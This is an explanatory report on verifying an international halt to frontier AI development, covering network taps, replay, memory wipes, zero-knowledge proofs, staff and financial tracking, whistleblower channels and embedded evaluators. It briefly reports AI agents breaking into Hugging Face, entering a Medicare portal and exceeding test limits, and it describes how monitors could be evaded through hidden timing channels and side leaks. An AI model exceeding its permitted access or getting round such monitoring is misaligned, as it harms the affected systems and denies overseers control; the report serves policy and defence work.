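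According to the UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), inspectors could now or soon verify how a data center divides its computing between training and inference. Cankaya, a researcher at MIRI, argues in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* that this would not be enough to stop covert development, because inspectors would learn little about which models ran or what they did. Cankaya wants evidence that identifies each piece of work.

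Simple sensors probably can't reliably show whether chips are being used for training or inference. Chips report their own power use, temperature and memory traffic, and Cankaya describes a demonstration in which a language model used such readings to tell training from inference. But the owner controls the chips and could falsify the readings. Even accurate power readings can mislead. One researcher had an AI system train a small neural network so that its power use, plotted over time, roughly traced the outline of a reclining man. Someone with that much control over power use could presumably make training look like inference too.

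### Fingerprints of network traffic

A cluster that does secret work has to get the results out, so inspectors could watch the cables instead of the chips. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed a device for this. Used with Cankaya's wider system, it would work as follows:

1. Guards and inspectors make sure that data can enter or leave the cluster only through known cables.
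2. A network tap on each cable reads everything that passes.
3. The tap turns each block of data into a hash, a short string that works like a fingerprint. Any change to the data would change the hash, and nobody can work backward from the hash to the data.
4. The inspectors receive only the hashes, and the owner keeps the data.
5. Later the inspectors choose some hashes at random. The owner has to put the matching data into a sealed computer inside the data center, which examines it.

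The owner can't rewrite the records afterward, because altered data would no longer match the hashes. Losing the data counts as failing the check.

The inspectors' tap reads the owner's secrets, so the owner needs to know that it sends out only hashes. A glass splitter gives the owner a copy of everything the tap sends, and the owner recalculates the hashes to check them. The design needs no chip that both sides trust. According to Cankaya, nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build such electronics and succeeded only with extremely simple circuits. A splitter is just fused strands of glass, which either side can examine under a microscope.

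Someone could still hide messages in the timing of the traffic or in spare fields of its addressing information. A device called an active warden would even out the timing and fill those fields with random numbers. If one side alone chose the numbers, it could hide a message in them. Both sides would therefore commit to secret values and then reveal them, and the device would use the combination.

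Ordinary network taps are a mature technology. For example, the company that runs the Frankfurt stock exchange used 60 devices to capture and time its network traffic. As of April 2026, the version meant to withstand a hostile government had been designed but not built, and Cankaya and colleagues estimated that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. The most advanced active warden that Cankaya knows of is a network switch that researchers at Rice University reprogrammed.

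Training is harder to record than inference. For inference, taps around a group of a few hundred chips can capture the prompts and answers, which take up little space. In a large training run, chips all over the cluster exchange huge amounts of data. Inspectors would need either a perimeter around the whole cluster or taps that could keep up with its internal traffic. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* lists unsolved problems with tapping the internal cables, including whether the light would need amplifying after a splitter divides it, and recommends starting with a pilot that covers only inference.

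### Running the work again

A matching hash proves that the owner kept the right data, but the data might still come from forbidden work. Inspectors can check by having the sealed computer repeat some of the work, a method known as replay. If the records show that an approved model received a prompt and gave a particular answer, the computer runs that model on the same prompt to see whether the answers match. Traffic from a secret training run would not match. Cankaya proposes hiding the recorded answer from the fast machine that repeats the work, so that a compromised machine couldn't copy it, and having a simpler device compare the answers.

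Inspectors need to repeat only a tiny part of the work to expose cheating on a large scale. If a fraction *p* of the records is false and inspectors check *n* of them at random, their chance of finding at least one false record is

*1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

A data center might answer 10 million requests a day and use 100,000 false records, or 1 percent, to hide forbidden work. Inspectors who check 300 records would have about a 95 percent chance of catching at least one false one, even though they would see only one record in 33,000. The same 300 checks would work equally well at a site with ten times as many requests and the same share of false records. If only 0.1 percent of the records were false, the chance would drop to 26 percent, and inspectors would need 3,000 checks to get back to 95 percent.

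These percentages refer to records, not to the amount of computing, so one false record could hide a very large calculation unless the rules limited how much work a record could cover. The formula also assumes that every check gives the right answer. If inspectors recognized a false record only half the time, their 95 percent chance would fall to 78 percent.

Hardware faults would also cause false alarms. If they made one in 10,000 records from honest operators fail to match, inspectors making 300 checks a day at each of 1,000 clusters would get about 30 false alarms a day in total. An operator who cheated could then blame the resulting mismatch on a fault. Cankaya wants both sides to agree beforehand on an investigation that reveals more at each stage until the cause is clear.

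Running the same AI calculation twice doesn't always give the same result. Chips round off numbers as they go, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total slightly, which sometimes changes the next word of an answer. Companies can prevent this with software that keeps the order the same. The AI companies DeepSeek and Thinking Machines use such software in production training. DeepSeek reports a minimal effect on speed, while Thinking Machines reports a 5 percent slowdown.

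Another solution is to let the order vary but record what determines it, such as the type of chip, the software version and the number of requests processed together. Cankaya used this information to reproduce the exact rounding of a model with 4 billion parameters. The program was a proof of concept that Cankaya had not yet made efficient, and the largest commercial systems may be harder to reproduce.

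Replay can confirm which program ran, but someone still has to decide whether the program counts as training. Rice's theorem rules out a perfect test for arbitrary programs. For inference, inspectors can avoid this problem by using a list of approved models and software. A newer proposal would let the owner keep the model secret, but the owner would have to be able to reproduce any answer using only a frozen copy of the model, a few megabytes of input and a limited amount of computing. According to one of the proposal's developers, training on a trillion tokens would exceed those limits about a millionfold.

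In the simplest version of replay, a computer that the inspectors trust handles the owner's models and customers' data, so inspection again conflicts with secrecy. Cankaya suggests using at least three computers, one trusted by the owner, one by the inspectors and one by a third party, and releasing a result only if all of them produce it. Slowing any leak also makes it harder to steal a whole model. At 1,000 bits per second, a model with a trillion one-byte parameters would take about 250 years to leak, though a page describing a better training method would take less than a minute.

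### Traffic limits and memory wipes

Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal, also includes methods that reveal much less about the work. In a training cluster, racks of chips exchange updates over a fast internal network, while prompts and answers travel over a separate one. The owner could remove the fast network and accept a speed limit on the other. By one rough estimate, a rack that serves a language model needs only a few megabytes per second. Under a limit of 10 megabytes per second, a rack would take about 28 hours to send a full update for a model with a trillion one-byte parameters.

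This method is weaker against distributed training, which needs much less communication. If updates for a trillion-parameter model could be compressed as heavily as Covenant-72B's were, a rack would need about 46 minutes to send one. If it sent an update after every five minutes of calculation, training would take roughly ten times as long as without the limit. But Covenant-72B's training used only about 20 copies of the model, and a frontier project would need to coordinate thousands of racks. Researchers have done little work on training at that scale under such a strict limit, so the actual slowdown is hard to predict.

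A traffic limit also suits some services better than others. A company that generates video has to send far more data than one that generates text, so a limit high enough for its customers might also allow a hidden training run.

Slow training has to store its progress somewhere, so inspectors could also require regular memory wipes. Each rack would erase all its memory and reload an approved model. This would destroy any hidden progress not already sent out through the slow connection.

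Inspectors can't trust the owner's claim that a memory is empty, so they have the machine fill it. They send a random starting number, and the machine uses it to calculate a value for every location in memory. They ask for the values at locations chosen at random and give the machine too little time to recalculate them or fetch them from elsewhere. A machine that keeps answering correctly must have stored almost all the values, which leaves hardly any room for other data. The machine has to fill all its memory and disks at the same time, or the owner could move data from one to another between checks.

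By August 2026, Amodo Design had published early results for this method, which samdorey describes in *Memory Wipes*. The table separates the company's measurements from its estimates. A GB200 tray is one of the servers in a rack of recent Nvidia chips.

| Equipment | Result | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Raspberry Pi 5, a small hobby computer | Wiped more than 1,900 of 2,000 megabytes of working memory, and an attached drive | Complete test of the basic method |
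| One 1-terabyte drive | About 1 hour 35 minutes to fill | Measured |
| GB200 tray without its disks | About 43 minutes | Estimated from tests on an older chip, the H200 |
| GB200 system with 15 terabytes of disk storage | Possibly more than 24 hours | Estimated from the single drive |

The often-quoted figure of 24 hours is therefore an estimate, not a measurement from wiping a GB200. It assumes that the machine fills its disks one after another, and Amodo plans to study whether it could fill them in parallel. The drive in the test was advertised as writing 4,000 megabytes per second, but it slowed sharply after the first 12 gigabytes and averaged about 160.

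Keeping disks outside the racks might avoid most of the delay. A 43-minute wipe every day would take about 3 percent of a machine's time, not counting the checks and reloading. With a limit of 10 megabytes per second, a rack could receive at most 864 gigabytes between wipes, slightly less than one uncompressed update for the trillion-parameter model.

Amodo corrected its first published times because the calculation had left out part of the security requirement. It expects to reduce the memory that cannot be wiped to less than about one gigabyte by using a very small operating system. But solid-state drives contain spare capacity that a computer normally can't reach, and one researcher tentatively estimated that this could leave about 110 terabytes unwiped in a full rack. Network switches also have memory, and Amodo has not yet worked out how to erase it.

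### Proofs that keep the model secret

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a statement is true without revealing the private information behind it. An AI model's owner would first give inspectors a hash of the model, so that the owner could not swap in a different one later. Inspectors would then pick an answer at random, and the owner would calculate a proof that this model had produced it. The inspectors could check the proof without seeing the model's parameters, although most current systems reveal its general design, such as the number of layers.

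These proofs take a lot of computing. Cankaya cites ZKML, a system that needed about an hour on 128 processor cores for a model with just 81 million parameters. A more recent system, zkLLM, took 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 chip to prove that a model with 13 billion parameters had processed 2,048 tokens correctly. In 2026 another researcher found that, for tiny models, proving one output token took more than a million times as long as producing it.

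Checking a random sample could make proofs practical even if proving a token takes a million times as much computing as generating it. An owner who set aside 0.1 percent of a data center's computing for proofs could then prove one token in every billion. Cankaya gives an example in which 200,000 chips answer 17 billion requests a day. At zkLLM's speed, 100 of those chips could produce about 11,000 proofs daily. If every proof succeeded, inspectors could be 95 percent confident that fewer than 0.028 percent of the requests were false.

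That small remainder could be almost 5 million requests a day. The example also uses a model far smaller than frontier models. Cankaya calculates that each proof for a model 100 times larger would need ten times as much computing, if zkLLM's requirements kept growing at the rate its developers measured.

Researchers still disagree about how much a cheat could do with the unproved answers. The researcher who measured the millionfold overhead first thought that a cheat could use false tokens to smuggle out only a few gigabytes, then found an error and raised the estimate to tens of terabytes. Some specialists say that a proof would have to cover every token in a conversation, which could make long conversations take about 10,000 times more work to prove, but the same researcher doubts that this is necessary. Mistakes in some proof systems have also let people "prove" false statements.

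### A state that owns the building

Each of these tests covered one component, usually on small equipment and without an owner who was trying to cheat. None shows that taps, replay, traffic limits and wipes would work together in a large data center, or that the combination could resist a state that owned the building. Cankaya presents the full system as a working draft and invites experts to find its flaws before anyone attacks a physical version.

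A state would control the data center's walls, wiring, power supply and staff. It could build a private copy of the monitoring equipment and practice on it until an attack worked reliably. Taps are useful only if data has no other way out, but computers can leak data through radio waves, sound and power lines. Cankaya thinks inspectors could realistically keep such leaks below kilobits per second, but not stop them entirely. Engineers have yet to demonstrate some of the proposed defenses, including power-line filters that can be mass-produced.

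Inspectors have one advantage over defenders in ordinary computer security. A state that wants to appear compliant has to defeat every layer each time and leave records that still look right years later, when inspectors may have better software, and a single failure may expose it. If a state no longer cares about being caught, it can cut the cables, and the equipment can then only alert everyone that it has done so.

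### When the equipment could be ready

Harack and colleagues, led by researchers at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, rate rules about computing in data centers as unverifiable in 2025 but verifiable after five years of serious effort, though they think a few years might be enough. According to *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), the technology in Plan A would take one to two years to develop.

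The two estimates may describe different tasks. Harack and colleagues deliberately made pessimistic assumptions, for example that an agreement would have to cover secret military and intelligence work. Developing a device is also quicker than installing it in every large data center and persuading two rival governments to trust it. A pilot at one working site would help show which estimate is more realistic.

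Money is probably a smaller obstacle than time. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* estimates that the initial equipment for Plan A would cost single-digit billions, and that the plan would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data center. Cankaya expects companies and governments to accept monitoring more readily if it costs less than 10 percent of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 percent.

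### Switching the chips off

If governments wanted a halt before this equipment was ready, they could switch the chips off. Inspectors would then need to know only whether a chip was running, not what it was calculating. They could record serial numbers, disconnect the racks, put seals on the power connections and install cameras, much as nuclear inspectors do with stored material. They would return without warning to check that nothing had changed.

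A power meter is far more useful at a closed data center than at a working one, because a closed site needs power for little more than lighting and security. If the owner secretly restarted 1,000 H100s, they would draw about 1.4 megawatts, which should stand out as long as the meters covered every source of power. Inspectors would also have to check a random sample of serial numbers to make sure nobody had removed the chips.

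Shutting down the chips reveals almost no secrets, but customers lose every service the chips provided. The owner could also restart them quickly if the agreement collapsed. Removing essential parts and storing them elsewhere would slow a restart and give other governments more time to respond.

Governments could reduce the cost by letting some chips run approved models at a few closely guarded sites. Those chips would still need taps, replay or constant human supervision. The owners of the idle chips would also have a strong reason to lobby for switching them back on.

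## What staff, money and company records reveal

Anyone who hides a data center still has to find people to run it and pay the companies that equip it. Inspectors can look for traces of those people and payments without knowing where the chips are, so they are most useful for finding a site that satellites have missed.

### Keeping track of the people who matter

Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, and that a much smaller group, probably in the hundreds, is critical to frontier development. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and tens of millions may know the basics of the technology. A MIRI researcher guessed that without the top 500 people, frontier algorithms would improve at about a third of the current rate, but said this was a gut estimate.

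If the critical group really is that small, inspectors could know every member by name. That would help because a few talented people could make important progress without breaking the proposed limit on private chips. MIRI cites early research in which about two thirds of recent algorithmic innovations took less computing power to develop than 16 H100s provide.

Job records might show that a dozen colleagues left one laboratory for an employer with no visible product. Travel records might show specialists making repeated trips to a town with no AI company. A gap in publications can also be a clue. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing papers on nuclear fission, and wrote to Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb. Such a gap is weaker evidence today, because AI companies keep many of their methods secret for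 commercial reasons.

Suppose inspectors follow 5,000 people, and 4 percent of them, or 200, drop out of public view each year for innocent reasons such as illness, a new baby or work at a start-up that hasn't announced its plans. A covert project that recruited 20 people would barely change the total, though inspectors might notice if all 20 had worked together before. If inspectors followed all 70,000 conference attendees, they would have 2,800 innocent disappearances a year to explain.

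Watching so many people because of what they know would be a serious intrusion, and almost all of them would have done nothing wrong. The China Initiative, a US Justice Department program that ran from 2018 to 2022, aimed to catch economic spies, but many of its cases accused academics of failing to disclose ties to Chinese institutions. Several of these cases collapsed, including one against Gang Chen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, whom prosecutors charged in January 2021 before dropping the case a year later. A narrower scheme could cover only people who accept it as a condition of their job, much as Americans with security clearances agree to report their foreign travel. Even then, a repressive government could use the list to stop its researchers from leaving.

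Tracking people will become less useful as AI systems take over more of the research. If AI did 90% of the work of a 500-person project, the project would need only about 50 people, and the AI systems would leave no record of job changes or travel. The project's owner would still need chips to run them, so a good chip count could make up for some of the lost evidence. MIRI's researchers give this loss of evidence as one of their main reasons for wanting an agreement soon.

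### Following the money

Procurement records can identify who bought a project's chips, transformers and cooling units. Customs forms can show where a shipment went, and bank records can connect a shell company to its funders. The smuggling allegations against Megaspeed came from comparing import and inventory figures.

*AML for AI as a verification mechanism*, a proposal on an internet forum, would combine such records with building permits, electricity figures and job advertisements. AML stands for "anti-money-laundering". The author admits spending very little time on the idea and taking the example data sources from a chatbot. Acquaintances of the author have built a tool that searches Ukraine's public procurement website to estimate how much computing capacity the country has.

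The UN's scientific advisers also compare AI to banking, where firms have to check their customers' identities. In one scheme they describe, a developer would notify its government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the company renting out the computers would confirm the notification before granting access. This could stop a small group that had to rent computers, but would do little about a state that owned its chips.

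Banks' experience suggests that financial monitoring would produce many alerts for each discovery. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large American banks, reported in 2018 that 19 institutions had reviewed about 16 million alerts in a year and filed 640,000 reports. At the median bank, investigators followed up on 4 percent of the reports. If that share held across all 19 institutions, about one alert in 600 led to a follow-up. The institute wanted lighter rules, and a report that nobody follows up at once may still help a later case. But the UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities were seizing less than 1 percent of laundered money, so the reporting had not stopped much of it.

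A search for AI projects might do better because few businesses need thousands of AI chips and 14 megawatts of power. Suppose 10,000 companies buy heavy electrical equipment each year, and a screening rule wrongly flags 5 percent of them, giving investigators 500 false alarms. If investigators acted only when a second, unrelated record with the same error rate also looked suspicious, they would have about 25. But they would also miss more real projects. If each record exposed 80 percent of them, requiring both would expose only 64 percent. There could also be more than 25 false alarms, because an honest company that was growing quickly might look suspicious in both records.

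A company's auditors, lenders and tax inspectors can all ask why it spent $300 million on 10,000 H100 chips that earn nothing, although a technology giant might hide that sum among its ordinary purchases. A government can classify the whole transaction. The United States publishes little more than the totals of its intelligence spending, which came to about $106 billion in the 2024 budget year, and $300 million is less than 0.3 percent of that. A government also employs the people who keep its customs and tax records, so foreign inspectors would learn more from suppliers in other countries.

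Those suppliers' records are only as reliable as the people who control them. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a New York Times report that US intelligence officials had concluded a former Megaspeed executive was a Chinese intelligence asset with a close relationship to Nvidia's chief executive. China called the spying accusations groundless, and Nvidia said its board had no reason to believe anyone had compromised company secrets, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026). Inspectors who depended on one company's sales records would still want an independent way to check them.

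### A channel for informants

Insiders can explain what a building is for, which satellite images and bank records rarely show. Insiders exposed the Soviet biological weapons program and several secret nuclear sites, but most had to flee or deal secretly with a foreign government. A whistleblower channel would give them a legal way to report.

Baker and colleagues suggest that staff should report privately and only on a narrow range of subjects, to limit what other secrets they reveal. Rival states could set up an international office that accepts encrypted reports from anyone. Each government would make such reports legal, even if a contract or secrecy law forbade them, and require employers to tell staff how to send one. The office would compare a report with chip records and satellite images, then ask for an inspection without revealing what had prompted it. Other countries would offer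 refuge to endangered informants and their families. Inspectors could also interview employees at random, making it harder for an employer to work out who had talked.

The hard part is getting a government to let its citizens tell foreigners about classified work. In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at Israel's nuclear center, gave the *Sunday Times* photographs and details of the country's nuclear weapons program. Israeli agents lured him to Rome and abducted him, and he served 18 years in prison in Israel, much of it in solitary confinement.

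Whistleblower protections in 2026 are much narrower than such a channel would need. A California law in force since January forbids developers of the largest models from punishing certain safety staff who report a catastrophic danger, or a breach of the law, to state or federal authorities. It also requires the biggest developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. The EU's general whistleblower law has covered breaches of the AI Act since August, and the EU's AI Office has an encrypted reporting tool. Neither law would protect an American or Chinese engineer who told a foreign inspector about a classified project.

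Rewards for informants already work across borders. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants a share of the fines their information brings in, and in 2014 it awarded more than $30 million to someone living abroad. It also has to sort through many tips. In its 2024 budget year it received almost 25,000, more than 14,000 of them from two people, and paid 47 informants.

Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programs and interviews to work, citing their strong record in other fields. Baker and colleagues are less sure, because these methods may not work well on small, loyal teams. Much of the record comes from companies and government agencies whose staff could go to a court or a newspaper. Secret state projects are harder to expose this way, so Baker and colleagues' caution seems right for the projects that matter most.

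### How numbers affect leaks

If the people who know about a project decide independently whether to report it, the chance that at least one does so grows with the number of people who know and with *q*, the chance that any one of them reports it in a given year. The chance of catching a false record similarly grows with the number of checks.

The physicist David Robert Grimes (2016) tried to estimate *q* from three exposed scandals, including the US National Security Agency's mass surveillance, and got about four in a million per year. The table compares this with two higher, purely illustrative rates that a good channel might achieve.

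| People who understand the project | Grimes's rate | 1 in 1,000 a year | 1 in 100 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.008 percent | 2 percent | 18 percent |
| 200 | 0.08 percent | 18 percent | 87 percent |
| 2,000 | 0.8 percent | 86 percent | Almost certain |

At the highest rate, a year without a report would be good evidence that no project with 200 knowing participants existed, but at Grimes's rate it would be almost no evidence. His estimate uses only secrets that came out, which makes leaks look more common than they are, but it also counts thousands of employees who probably knew nothing, which makes leaks look rarer. People in a secret project also don't decide independently whether to report it, because managers choose them for loyalty and one arrest can silence the rest.

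### The Manhattan Project

The American effort to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War is the best-known test of how well a large workforce can keep a secret. It cost about $2 billion and employed about 130,000 people at its peak in 1944. Most of them worked on construction or in the factories at Oak Ridge and Hanford and never learned what they were making. The Army put the money in its general budget, and only a few members of Congress knew what the money was for. Senator Harry Truman, who was investigating waste in war spending, asked about the plants, but the secretary of war persuaded him to stop.

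The Manhattan Project's secrecy was imperfect. Security officers handled more than 1,500 cases of leaked classified information, and in March 1944 a Cleveland newspaper printed an article about a mysterious scientific town in New Mexico. But wartime censors had asked editors to keep quiet, and the public did not find out about the bomb until the United States dropped one on Hiroshima.

Soviet intelligence did much better. It had sources in Britain from 1941 and later at Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bomb. When Truman became president in April 1945 and received a full briefing, Soviet officials had been reading secret reports on the work for years. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, and several other spies passed on so much that the first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, closely copied the American plutonium design. Investigators identified Fuchs only after that test.

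Public silence from a big workforce is therefore weak evidence that no secret project exists, at least in wartime and when workers have no safe way to report one. Spies can discover a project that hasn't leaked publicly, but they don't always succeed. Germany and Japan had strong reasons to look for an American bomb, yet learned little. The Soviet Union did find out about it, but used the information to build its own bomb instead of exposing the project. A government that discovered a rival's covert AI project might likewise copy it instead of reporting it.

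Workers on a covert AI project might be more willing to talk than the Manhattan Project's scientists were. Many of those scientists feared that Germany would build a bomb first, whereas an AI worker who thought the project could kill everyone would have a strong reason to stop it. But a government starting today could choose a much smaller team and avoid recruiting anyone who believed the project was that dangerous.

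### The prospects for lie detection

If inspectors could reliably tell when someone was lying, they could ask a country's leaders and senior engineers whether a covert project existed. A 2006 review by Bond and DePaulo of earlier experiments found that people without help correctly judged statements true or false 54 percent of the time, barely better than guessing. Baker and colleagues mention that better lie detection might strengthen interviews, but warn that governments could abuse it.

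A polygraph records breathing, pulse and sweating while someone answers questions. A 2003 review by the US National Academies considered a hypothetical group of 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, and assumed a polygraph more accurate than the reviewers thought likely in practice. If examiners set it to catch eight of the spies, about 1,600 honest employees would also fail. If they set it so that only about 40 honest employees failed, they would catch two spies. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, passed two polygraph tests while spying for Moscow.

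Newer lie-detection methods have not solved this problem. In a 2011 experiment by Ganis and colleagues, brain scans identified every participant who was hiding something, but only a third of them after they learned a simple countermeasure. A language model that von Schenk and colleagues tested in 2024 could tell whether written statements were true about 67 percent of the time, but the statements were about weekend plans, and the writers had little to lose.

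Suppose a future lie-detection test were right 99 percent of the time, and inspectors used it on 1,000 officials, ten of whom knew about a covert project. About ten officials who knew and ten who didn't would fail. Inspectors could reasonably investigate 20 people, so such a test would be very valuable. A state could still keep most officials ignorant of the project so that they could honestly deny it. Inspectors would therefore have to insist on questioning the people with access to the most closely guarded programs. The project's security staff could also use the test to find anyone who planned to talk.

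### How long companies took to report incidents

Several AI accidents in 2026 show how slowly information can leave a company, even one that isn't running a secret project. In June an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, entered a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. The Australian government was not told until September. Google confirmed in September what one of its Gemini models had done during a test in May. These delays of roughly three and four months were long enough for an entire training run.

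Outsiders sometimes noticed incidents first. In July a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI concluded four days later that its own agents had probably carried it out. In August OpenAI (2026) described other incidents, identified by two of its outside testing partners, in which models had exceeded a test's intended limits. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California has since sued the company, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", a number no court has yet tested.

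Working out what had happened may have taken up part of each delay. But these accidents left traces on other people's computers, and a forbidden training run inside a company's own data center might not. Legal reporting deadlines help only with the events they cover. California's law gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but it counts a loss of control only if it causes death or injury, so developers may not have to report a break-in that hurts nobody.

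### Evaluators inside OpenAI

Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then pledged on 12 September to do the same. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, names four organizations. Their work mostly concerns alignment, meaning whether models do what their developers intend.

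| Evaluator | What it will examine | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert the controls on them | Six people for four months |
| METR | Bad behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

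OpenAI's outside evaluators have much less access than its employees do. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for security or commercial reasons and choose which staff Apollo's evaluators meet. The blogger thezvi adds in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the evaluators can't read OpenAI's internal messages and won't check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* confirms that Transluce staff will work on site, but according to thezvi they can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

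Earlier outside work had similar limits. When METR (2026) evaluated the model GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve what it published. The three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack spent six days at OpenAI. Mother Jones reports that they had so much to read that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents with "significantly worse judgment" than people.

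Apollo Research won the right to publicly describe the conditions and limits of its work, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). It can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can report that OpenAI refused to confirm something. Readers would then at least know where the gaps were.

Employees may also be afraid to help. OpenAI recently fired three safety researchers closely involved with the Hugging Face investigation, ostensibly for sharing information improperly with outside collaborators. All three regard the new arrangements as a retreat from Altman's pledge. thezvi argues that the firings, justified or not, could discourage others from speaking to evaluators.

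MIRI's researchers propose that the United States and China each place auditors in organizations that used to do frontier research, to confirm that the research has stopped. They compare this to American nuclear power plants, each of which has two resident government inspectors. Such auditors would need to see staff assignments, computing logs and internal messages, including those of teams the company would prefer them not to meet. Their job would differ from that of an evaluator who tests the models OpenAI provides, because they would be looking for forbidden work.

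### Accords, audit laws and the US-China dialogue

On 29 September the heads of six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) lists four layers of oversight: controls on models, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor, and a committee of independent directors. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies agreed in early December to hire the auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" for the board committees to meet by then.

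The accord has no enforcement mechanism. In Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official who negotiated security agreements with companies notes that the signatories only "believe" that each company "should" adopt the four layers. Government lawyers would delete both words, because nobody could show that a company had broken such a promise. The Federal Trade Commission's investigation of several AI companies has more force, since Baker Botts expects it to compel testimony and documents, but it concerns unfair practices and risks to consumers.

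The government may also learn about incidents sooner. CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* reports that a federal task force is developing ways for AI companies to warn officials about breaches and similar problems. These would address the delays of 2026 if companies used them, but the public and other countries might still not learn about the incidents.

Illinois has passed an audit law, which could give outside auditors a firmer basis for their work than a contract the company negotiates. The law's future depends partly on Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) describes the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill that would bar new state obligations on AI developers in areas including third-party audits and incident reporting. On 19 November, one of the bill's two sponsors proposed keeping state laws that are more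 protective than the bill. The new House of Representatives will take up the question in January. Even a strong audit law would cover only developers the state can regulate, and an auditor who examines a company's books may never learn of a project the company kept out of them.

The United States and China agreed in September to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it would meet by November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models, and that they had agreed on a direct channel to alert each other to serious incidents. When Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, they promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump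 as China's best option to contain chip row*. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) quotes Xi as calling for coordination to keep AI under human control.

Bessent later said the presidents had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions. But TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The alert channel also can't be relied on to uncover secret projects, because each government decides what to tell the other. Neither the dialogue nor the American measures give anyone the right to look for a classified project in either country or for an undeclared cluster anywhere else.

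## Estimates of a hidden project's size and progress

No search for hidden chips, buildings or people will find everything, so anyone designing an agreement also has to ask how far a project could get with what the search missed. The earlier inequality included this as *D(s)*, the time a covert project of size *s* needs to reach a dangerous level. Nobody can measure *D(s)* directly, so forecasters estimate how many chips an actor could hide, then how quickly the actor could progress with them.

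### How many chips an actor could hide

The most detailed estimate comes from the AI Futures Project, whose Plan A scenario of July 2026 delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. In a supplement on covert projects, the group assumes that China starts competently diverting chips a year before the deal and that the United States competently carries out Plan A's policies. It estimates with 80 percent confidence that China could hold between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing capacity when the deal begins, without the United States getting "unambiguous evidence" of a violation.

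China could hide a larger share if it started three years early, or if the American government neglected its export controls. American officials might have plenty of ambiguous evidence, such as missing shipments, and still be unable to prove a violation.

In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, so the interval runs from 200,000 to 2.8 million. The group's median was about 1.5 million, before allowing for the chance that somebody later finds the chips. In one branch of the scenario, the group assumes that a covert Chinese project under a hydroelectric dam has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, a third of the group's median.

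MIRI's estimate is much rougher. In November 2025, a researcher on its Technical Governance Team, which drafted the agreement that Scher and colleagues propose, guessed that monitoring would miss between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents. The researcher gave no calculation and wrote that "nobody knows." Owners might hide chips before the agreement began, or buy gaming chips in bulk and modify them, though investigators would probably notice such large purchases.

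| | AI Futures Project | MIRI researcher |
|---|---|---|
| **What the figure covers** | Chips that China could divert before a deal | All chips that monitoring misses |
| **H100-equivalents** | 200,000 to 2.8 million | 10,000 to 500,000 |
| **Share of the world's stock** | 0.1 to 1.4 percent of 200 million | 0.05 to 2.5 percent, if the stock is 20 million |
| **How they reached it** | A model, about which the team's members had different intuitions | A guess |

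The two ranges are similar as shares of the world's chips. They differ in absolute numbers mostly because Plan A starts when there are ten times as many chips, and Scher and colleagues argue that the absolute number determines the danger. If they are right, waiting three years for a deal could leave ten times as many chips hidden, even if inspectors did their work equally well.

Past smuggling suggests that MIRI's upper figure may be too low. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had already brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. But much of that equipment probably went to ordinary companies, and inspectors working with the Chinese government could find some of it.

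### Why the project might need more than a decade

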